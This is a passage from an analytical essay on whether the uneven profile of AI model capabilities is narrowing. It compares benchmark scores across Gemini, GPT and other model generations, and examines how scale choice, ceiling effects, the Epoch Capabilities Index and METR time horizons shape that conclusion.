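| Sorting numbers (18) | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers and letters (18) | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion (45) | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures (39) | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
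| Anomaly detection (49) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |
| Gap between best and worst | 66.8 | 68.5 | 45.3 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 20.4 |
| Standard deviation | 19.4 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

In raw percentages, the spread clearly shrank. The paper calls the six models generations, but they are three pairs, each with a cheaper Flash model and a stronger Pro model. The gap also narrowed within each line, from 66.8 to 30.6 points for Flash and from 68.5 to 20.4 for Pro. Some subtests are short, but chance is unlikely to explain the narrowing. Even at the ends of the published 95% confidence intervals that least favour a narrowing, the gap was at least 50 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and at most 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

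Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the same scores differently. They call the growth "highly uneven" and suspect that the unevenness reflects a limit in how the models are built that more data and computing power might not overcome. Their main evidence is that the models learned to do algebra in words much sooner than algebra in pictures, although the mathematics is the same. They also cite slow progress in anomaly detection.

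Both readings describe something real, since weak skills can only catch up if skills improve at different rates. Between the first model and the last, algebra in pictures gained 67 points and vocabulary gained 4. Differences like this closed much of the gap between weak and strong skills.

The evidence for a lasting limit looks weaker in the newest models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 points higher on algebra in words than on algebra in pictures. Two generations later, the difference was less than 3 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 items right in both versions.

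Anomaly detection supports their reading better. It was Gemini 1.5 Flash's fourth-best subtest but became Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst as other skills overtook it. But the abstract's description of this kind of visual skill as "largely stagnant" fits only the first three models, after which the score rose from 53% to 80%. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also consider a more ordinary explanation, that the models have seen too little suitable visual training data. If so, a targeted fix could remove the weakness without redesigning the models.

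Two problems weaken the table's support for the transient view. Seven of Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine scores are above 97%, so some of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also expect the benchmark to be too easy to measure progress in future models.

They also report no human scores for the new tests, so we can't calculate J or tell whether 80% on anomaly detection is worse than an average person would do. Some of the fastest progress was on tasks that are hard for people, such as picking out the exact reverse of a string of several hundred digits. That improvement reduced the spread in the table, but it may have made the models' abilities less like ours.

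### What their statistical model tests

The paper also includes a statistical analysis, which might seem to settle whether growth was uneven. It models the probability p that a Gemini model answers an item correctly:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = constant + model version + subtest + item

The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p). Each model version has a single number by which it multiplies those odds relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The estimates are 1.68 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 5.44 for 2.5 Flash, 10.22 for 2.5 Pro, 31.97 for 3.0 Flash and 51.92 for 3.1 Pro. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of getting an item right, a factor of 51.92 would give Gemini 3.1 Pro a 98% chance.

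The subtest term allows anomaly detection to be harder than vocabulary, for example. But the term is the same for every Gemini version, so the analysis assumes that a new version multiplies the odds by the same factor on all nine subtests. The analysis shows very convincingly that the newer models are better overall, but it cannot show whether some skills improved faster than others, so the claim of uneven growth rests on the raw scores. Testing that claim would require an extra term that lets each subtest improve at its own rate, and a check of whether the data justify adding it.

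The researchers also tested six OpenAI models: the full and mini versions of o1, o3 and GPT-5.4. They report a similar pattern of uneven development in visual reasoning, but show it in a graph without a table of scores. o1-mini and o3-mini could not take images, so only four models have results on all nine subtests. The comparison suggests that the visual lag is not unique to Google's models, but it does not provide a second measurement of how much the spread shrank.

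### Ten abilities, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* covers a wider range of abilities. Its ten areas, each worth 10 points, come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how scores on different tests vary together.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
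| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 3.1 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score more than doubled, and the standard deviation across abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. The gap between the best and worst ability also grew, from 8 points to 10. Scores for several abilities rose a lot, but GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 on storing new memories, retrieving old ones and speed. Both models scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that tests for hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

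This increase is weak evidence for the lasting view, because it depends on a single ability and on measuring spread in points. If GPT-5 had scored 3 instead of 0 for storing memories, its standard deviation would have been 2.7, the same as GPT-4's. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from about 100% to 55%, because the average rose much faster than the spread.

The scale hides some differences at both ends. The version of GPT-4 in the study could not take in images or sound, so it got zero for visual and auditory processing. It could not score lower, however far it was from human ability. GPT-5 got 10 in mathematics, the maximum, so the profile would not show whether it was far better than an educated adult.

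Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores at all, since a strength in one area can then make up for a total failure in another. The alternative is a family of averages with a setting p:

AGIₚ = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here the sᵢ are the n scores, each out of 100. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For a model with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1. A model with two scores of 50 gets 50 at every p. Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

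By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The measure also rises when every skill improves, so the increase alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is more balanced. A fairer comparison is the share of the ordinary average that remains after the penalty for imbalance. That share is about a quarter for GPT-4 (7 out of 27) and about two fifths for GPT-5 (24 out of 58, the total that Fourati uses). Its increase agrees with the fall in relative spread.

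The exact figures deserve little weight. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 0.001 would double it to about 32%, even though 0.001 is also close to zero on a 100-point scale. Any measure that depends this heavily on the weakest skill will be sensitive to how it treats a zero. GPT-5 scores zero on storing memories, the same ability that determined whether its spread had grown.

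### Newer models

That score may be out of date. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 on the ten abilities, especially memory, if it runs in a harness that lets it work as an agent. He doubts that it would reach the human level on all of them. Nobody seems to have checked this guess with a full set of scores. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A new profile would be especially useful if it scored the model both with and without the harness.

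Researchers have repeated other tests across model generations, but an average over many questions doesn't measure spread. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same 615 questions. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of answers with nothing important missing rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. Those averages could rise equally whether the weaker disciplines caught up or fell further behind.

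Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between the top models of different developers. But two models could have the same average score, and even the same strengths and weaknesses, while each remained very uneven across tasks.

The evidence for the newest models is mostly scores on unrelated benchmarks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so this 56-point gap doesn't measure jaggedness. Without a human baseline for each benchmark, the lower score could be the more impressive one.

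The same list shows how much a harness can change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. That 37-point difference is larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst subtests, so a trend in spread means little unless the harness stays the same across generations.

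## Can the choice of scale create or hide a trend?

The choice of scale can create or hide a trend. From the oldest of the Gemini models to the newest, the gap between the best and worst scores fell by two thirds in percentage points but hardly changed in log-odds, another common scale for test scores. The result also depends on which human baseline and benchmarks are used, and adding a single test can turn a falling spread into a rising one.

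### Why scores near 100% must be close together

A ceiling effect is the loss of information when scores approach the highest a test allows, which also pushes the scores together. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 94.9% on the nine subtests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote. At that average, the gap between its best and worst scores can't exceed 46 points, which would take eight perfect scores and one of 54%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a gap of 67 points, so some narrowing was inevitable once the average had risen so far.

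Changing the scale can't recover the information lost when a test is too easy. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a simulation of a test on which about a quarter of the examinees answered everything correctly. Scoring methods with and without a bounded scale both distinguished about 43 levels of ability among the top fifth. Neither could distinguish more, because examinees with identical answers get identical estimates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 AI benchmarks, defines saturation similarly, as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models.

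### The Gemini scores in log-odds

The log-odds of a score p are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each additional unit requires a smaller gain in percentage points because the scale depends on the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, which may matter more to a user than going from 50% to 51%. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues use log-odds in their statistical model.

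Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 95.7% on vocabulary, its best subtest, and 28.9% on pattern completion, its worst. In log-odds, those scores are 3.1 and −0.9, a gap of 4.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.46% on vocabulary and 79.59% on anomaly detection, its worst subtest. In log-odds, those scores are 5.2 and 1.4, a gap of about 3.9.

This second gap is very sensitive to single errors. A score of 99.46% on 184 items means one error. With two errors the gap would be 3.2, and with none it would be infinite, since a perfect score has no finite log-odds. The calculation leaves out four other subtests on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores. A common remedy is to add half a right answer and half a wrong answer to every subtest, so that 18 out of 18 counts as odds of 18.5 to 0.5. The table uses this adjustment for the standard deviations in log-odds.

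| Measure of spread | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst, percentage points | 66.8 | 20.4 |
| Best minus worst, log-odds, without perfect scores | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 19.4 | 8.1 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Standard deviation without vocabulary, percentage points | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation without vocabulary, log-odds | 0.51 | 0.94 |

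Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that the models did about equally well on rare and common words, so the vocabulary subtest was close to its ceiling from the start, which is a good reason to try leaving it out. Without it, the spread falls by a third in percentage points and nearly doubles in log-odds. But several of the remaining subtests have only 18 items, and one more error on one of them would lower its log-odds by more than 1.

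Guessing matters too, because the vocabulary and pattern items have five options each. A model that guessed would get about 20%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 28.9% on patterns is barely better. If 20% counts as zero, the gap in log-odds between vocabulary and pattern completion falls from 4.9 to 3.9, a real narrowing but a much smaller one than in percentage points.

A change of scale can remove a difference in spread between two groups' scores. Suppose one group's scores are higher than the other's at every rank, from lowest to highest, and both distributions are continuous. Then some order-preserving change of scale makes the two groups differ by a constant amount. The mathematician G. E. H. Reuter first explored this theorem, but his proof is lost, and *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) supplies a new one. Now suppose a model has a very large number of skills and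 its successor is better at every rank. The theorem implies that on some scale every rank rose equally and the spread did not change. So anyone who says the spread has shrunk needs a reason to prefer the scale on which it shrank.

### Clipping can reverse the jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues limit extreme scores, which creates another ceiling. With a limit of 3, leads of 3.5 and 8 human standard deviations both count as 3, so the difference between them does not affect the jaggedness index J.

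The limit can even change the direction of a trend. Suppose a model scores −1 and 4 on two skills, and its successor scores 1 and 8. J falls from 2 to 1 with a limit of 3, but rises from 2.5 to 3.5 without one. Dropping the limit might give an infinite score for a task that no person can do, so a researcher could instead publish J at several limits. If the direction of the trend depends on the limit, the data do not show whether the model became smoother.

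### Lewis's argument that capability has no equal steps

Gregory Lewis made a more general objection in August 2026, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To say how much a model has improved, you need an interval scale, such as Celsius for temperature, on which one more unit always means the same increase. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale.

A test score has to measure the skill being tested, such as answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to track the ability people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both relationships can be loose if the scores are only used for ranking. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably the better mathematician. But we couldn't conclude that she is 50% better unless both relationships were almost exact.

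Equal gains in score can also differ greatly in value. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, even a small success rate could be transformative, and later improvements would matter less.

Lizka Vaintrob had made a similar point in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. A benchmark's designers choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and a model's score will jump when the model reaches a level with many tasks. Vaintrob's example is a model that suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems. The gain could reflect a broad improvement, or one new skill that lets the model solve 60 similar problems.

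Measuring jaggedness requires even more of a scale than Lewis asks for, because steps must be comparable across different skills. The jaggedness index treats one human standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual puzzles. This is a reasonable convention, but people may differ far more in one skill than in the other. Lewis also notes that designers of IQ tests avoid questions that depend on specialized knowledge, which makes people look smoother than they are. He adds that a bat would find humans jagged because they have superb vision but terrible biosonar.

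Readers of the post mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about how much it matters. One wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. Another replied that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, since one degree near absolute zero is much harder to achieve than one degree at room temperature. Engineers deal with this by choosing an outcome they need and checking whether their measurements predict it. A researcher taking that approach would ask, for example, whether the number of office tasks that still need a person is falling, rather than whether AI is becoming smoother in general.

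Lewis doesn't think every scale is equally good. People can often tell a large gap from a small one without exact units. A skill that rises from below the first percentile of people to above the average has improved a lot on any sensible scale. His argument is stronger against claims of small changes in spread and precise claims about how fast the spread is changing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index builds its scale

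The best-known attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values of C, because other models' scores link the tests.

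The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that guessing counts as 0%, and raises scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions to compensate. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to water's freezing and boiling points.

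The slopes show how percentages can mislead. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores for a model that improves steadily:

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138.8 | 37% | 20% | 17 |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 152.0 | 63% | 80% | 17 |

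The gap closes and then reopens, even though the model has only one underlying ability and its profile never changes. A researcher who stopped at the second row would report that the model's performance had become even.

The ECI summarizes a model's abilities in a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot capture them all. It also treats each benchmark as one unit, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Finally, it requires every benchmark to follow a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and slope.

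That last assumption creates the equal steps. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Lewis replies that the steps are equal only because the formula makes them equal. A straight line with a cut-off at each end fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-curve, though he concedes that switching between them would change only details. The larger problem is that different benchmarks may need different shapes, and if the method allows this, the scale can show only the order of the models. Lewis also cites a result that surprised Ho and colleagues. Many people found GPT-4 a bigger advance over GPT-3 than GPT-5 was over GPT-4, but on the scale the later advance may have been about double the earlier one. This may be because the early models had few scores.

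The ECI has a more basic limitation for measuring jaggedness, since it gives each model a single number and so can't show how its abilities vary across domains. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against comparing their growth, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Parallel lines on such a chart would therefore not be evidence that the skills improved at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses other language models as its baseline, so its results reflect what is hard for AI rather than for people.

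### Choosing the people and the tests

Gemini's jaggedness index depended on comparing it with entrants in mathematics competitions rather than ordinary adults. The choice of comparison group can also change whether a model counts as above the human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives an extreme case from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Experts in the subject scored 81%, while skilled people from outside it scored 22%, which is worse than guessing. The best model scored 95%. A model that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts and well below the experts.

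The Policy Lab tried to place nine groups of people on the same scale as the models. For a single-scale version, it removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, because people and models rank the difficulty of tests so differently. This makes the scale more consistent but discards the tests that show jaggedness most clearly. It then built a version with four separate skills, which includes those tests. The best models came out above average people on abstract puzzles in six of ten runs of the calculation and below them in the other four. Both groups of runs fitted the data equally well. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so there was little evidence to decide between the two results.

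Adding a new benchmark can raise the spread of a model's scores even when the model hasn't changed. ARC Prize (2026) released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%. Adding that score to the model's nine subtest scores raises their standard deviation from 8.1 to 29.4 points.

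The new test could also reverse the trend. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had taken it and scored 0%, the older model's standard deviation would be 24.2 points, and the spread would have grown from one model to the other instead of shrinking by more than half. Later models did far better on ARC-AGI-3, and for them the same test would make the spread fall steeply. A fair comparison requires choosing the tests before anyone knows the results and giving all of them to every model.

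The near-zero score is also partly due to the scoring rule. The Decoder notes that the 100% and the 0.26% are not on the same scale. The AI score depends on the square of the model's efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline to solve a level scores 25% on it. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later made it less sensitive to unusually good performances because, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one unlucky early choice could otherwise dominate a player's score.

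Changes in the mix of tests can also distort trends in general capability. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale became roughly twice as fast around April 2024. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, as developers began releasing models trained for reasoning. He estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from tests that suit the new models' strengths. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the models may also have improved faster.

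### What survives a change of scale

If one model beats another on a test, it still does in log-odds or on any other scale that preserves order. Ranking different skills within one model is harder, because 80% on one test may be more impressive than 95% on another. Human percentiles help, because a model at the 10th percentile of people in one skill and the 99th in another is uneven compared with those people, however each test converts answers into points. But percentiles stop being informative once a model beats everyone in the sample, and even the ranking of two models can depend on the mix of questions. Vaintrob gives the example of one system that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's standard problems and 20% of its hardest ones, while another solves 60% and 5%.

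A change of scale also can't alter whether a skill is above or below the level of a stated human group, as long as the people, tasks and conditions stay the same. A researcher can therefore count the skills on which a model does worse than the median adult, then repeat the count for the next model. The count shows whether the shortfalls are disappearing, but not how large they are. It also leaves out differences among the skills that are already above the human level, so it can't settle whether the spread will last.

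Task length has a natural unit, the time a person needs. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, but a test needs long enough tasks to measure a long horizon well.

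Even so, the result depends on whose completion times are used. Lewis notes that on tasks from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it recruited to be timed. Equal increases in minutes also don't represent equal gains in capability. If they did, the update from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Comparing skills by task length still requires choosing between differences and ratios. Suppose a model's horizon doubles from 10 to 20 minutes in one skill and from 100 to 200 minutes in another. The difference grows from 90 to 180 minutes, but the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Ratios have a practical advantage. If the people who set the times had all been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the ratio would be the same.

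## Do weak skills improve more slowly than strong ones?

In the broadest comparisons so far, weak skills mostly improve about as fast as strong ones, so the gap between them stays roughly the same. But Gemini gained the most on several of its weakest subtests, while Tesla's self-driving software has improved much more slowly than language models have at programming. A few skills get worse as models get larger.

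### How two slopes determine a gap

The test fits a straight line to each skill's scores. Call the strong skill's starting score a₁ and its slope b₁, and the weak skill's a₂ and b₂. After an amount of progress x,

gap = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)x

The gap closes when

x = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

but only if the weak skill has the steeper slope.

In the earlier example, the best skill scores 5, the worst scores −1 and the average person scores 0. Suppose the strong skill gains 1 point a year:

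| Weak skill's gain per year | Gap after 3 years | Gap closes after | Weak skill reaches the human average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 12 years | 8 months |
| 1 | 6 | Never | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Never | 2 years |
| 0 | 9 | Never | Never |

A weak skill that gains half a point a year falls further behind the strong one but still reaches the human average in two years. It stays below that average only if it stops improving, or improves so slowly that catching up is too far off to matter.

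### Time, size or general capability

Measuring improvement over time is the most useful for forecasting, but it combines the effects of larger models, better training methods, new harnesses and targeted fixes. Measuring improvement against training compute within one model family comes closer to isolating the effect of scale. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so most of that evidence comes from open models.

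Measuring a skill's improvement against general capability accounts for changes in the overall pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched its capabilities index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A skill whose horizon took 10 points to double would be improving half as fast relative to the index, however fast the index was rising. But the index is built from existing benchmarks, so a skill that few of them test can seem to improve slowly relative to it.

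Whether weak skills improve more slowly may depend on whether models are compared by release date or by size. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so the performance gap between the two kinds of task stayed about the same over time. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, where all the models were already stronger, so the gap widened with size.

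Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most types of job. Success rates, averaged over all the models, ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. This is good evidence that progress is broad, but the study left out the tasks where a lasting weakness is most likely. It covered only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and each prompt contained all the information the task needed.

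### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software. It used nine existing benchmarks, and a separate method for Tesla's self-driving data. Apart from an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests, the formula was

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. β measures how much harder longer tasks are. At METR's typical value of 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

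| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use seems to be improving at the same rate as software, but from a lower level. Its time horizon is 50 times shorter, which puts it 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 23 months, close to METR's own estimate of two years. If both keep doubling at that rate, computer use will stay about two years behind software but will eventually pass any fixed task length. Self-driving has been falling further behind. Its horizon has doubled about 0.6 times a year, compared with 3 times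 for software, so the ratio between them has grown about fivefold each year.

The computer-use result is based on limited data. OSWorld, the main benchmark, had only overall scores, so METR had to assume β was 0.6 there too. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a developer might fix without making the model better at planning. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether they would "see catch-up growth or stagnation", which is what the two views disagree about.

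Doubling times can mislead even with good data. If longer tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, yet success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to 70% in five quarters. When they reanalysed METR's original data, success fell four times as steeply with task length as it did in their own. With that slope, the same improvement in log-odds would have given a doubling time of about 11 months.

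Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of computer-use tasks, which nobody has shown, computer use was in this easier range in 2025 and its doubling time could lengthen.

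METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the software trend and again found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. For other domains, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If the comparison were repeated with those tasks now, the other domains could appear to catch up simply because the software test lacks tasks long enough to measure further progress.

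### Predicting separate skills from scale

Measuring slopes against compute used to require training a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used published scores for 77 open models from 21 families. They assumed that a few underlying capabilities determine every benchmark result:

Sₘ ≈ θ_f log Cₘ + ν_f

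Bᵢ,ₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

Sₘ lists model m's capabilities, and Cₘ is its training compute. For each family f, θ_f says how much of each capability additional compute buys, and ν_f is the starting point. Bᵢ,ₘ is the model's result on benchmark i, and γᵢ says how heavily that benchmark draws on each capability. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a slope for each benchmark:

slope of benchmark i in family f = γᵢ · θ_f

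Suppose that in one model family, ten times more compute adds 2 points of general capability and 0.5 points of programming. A benchmark that depends only on general capability, with a weight of 1, improves by 2 points. A benchmark that gives each capability a weight of 0.5 improves by 1.25 points. In a model family trained on more code, the second benchmark might improve faster than the first. Slow improvement on a benchmark in one family can therefore reflect how that family was trained.

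The approach worked well on the benchmarks of its day. Three capabilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. But the 97% measures differences between models, and a task that every model fails adds nothing to those differences, so the method could miss the weakest skills completely.

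Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimated separate slopes for four skills from 285 open models. Model size and the amount of training data are both on logarithmic scales:

| Skill | Slope against model size | Slope against training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 | 0.45 |
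| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Mathematical skill depends more on the amount of training data, while common sense depends more on the size of the model. A developer with a fixed budget therefore favours one or the other by choosing how large a model to train and how much data to use.

Following instructions has the flattest slopes, but this may not be a lasting weakness, because developers mostly teach that skill in a later stage of training. The chat versions of one family, Yi-1.5, were clearly better at it than the base versions and about the same at everything else. Part of the flatness also comes from the units. Cai and colleagues measure each skill in standard deviations of the differences between families, and they count a chat version as a separate family. Chat training creates large differences in following instructions, so the unit for that skill is large and its slopes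 look small.

### The four-axis index and its forecasts

None of these slopes shows when a skill will reach the human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index attempts this by putting nine groups of people on the same scales as the models. It gives every test-taker, human or AI, four abilities, s₁ to s₄, and assumes that

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ − d)))

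Here g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the weights w measure how much the benchmark draws on each ability. The formula adds the abilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The Policy Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

With only 6% of the possible scores available, about six for the average test-taker, repeated runs of the calculation at first split between two sets of axes. The Policy Lab then required experts to be at least as good as skilled non-experts on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members, but the runs still gave different results. They all gave the same set of axes only after the Lab also added a softer assumption that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last, and by more when more time has passed between them.

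The resulting index predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. It named its axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed, with a probability of 85% to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
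| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Reach experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because only older models took these tests | None |

The forecasts extrapolate from how fast the record score on each axis improved over a year and a half. If they are right, the models will mostly catch up with people on the three forecast axes within two years, as the transient view predicts.

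These dates are very uncertain, though. They come from six of the ten runs, and even there the 95% intervals extend several years further. In the other four runs, which ranked the best models lower on fluid intelligence, those models were about to pass every human group on agentic work. The assumption about model families is a particular problem for this test because, where a recent model has few scores, its estimated improvement comes partly from the assumption that new models improve. The Policy Lab left legacy question answering out of its forecasts for that reason, but the assumption also affects the other axes with few scores.

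Results from models released since then suggest that the agentic forecast was not too optimistic. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects, so the forecast about expert committees remains open.

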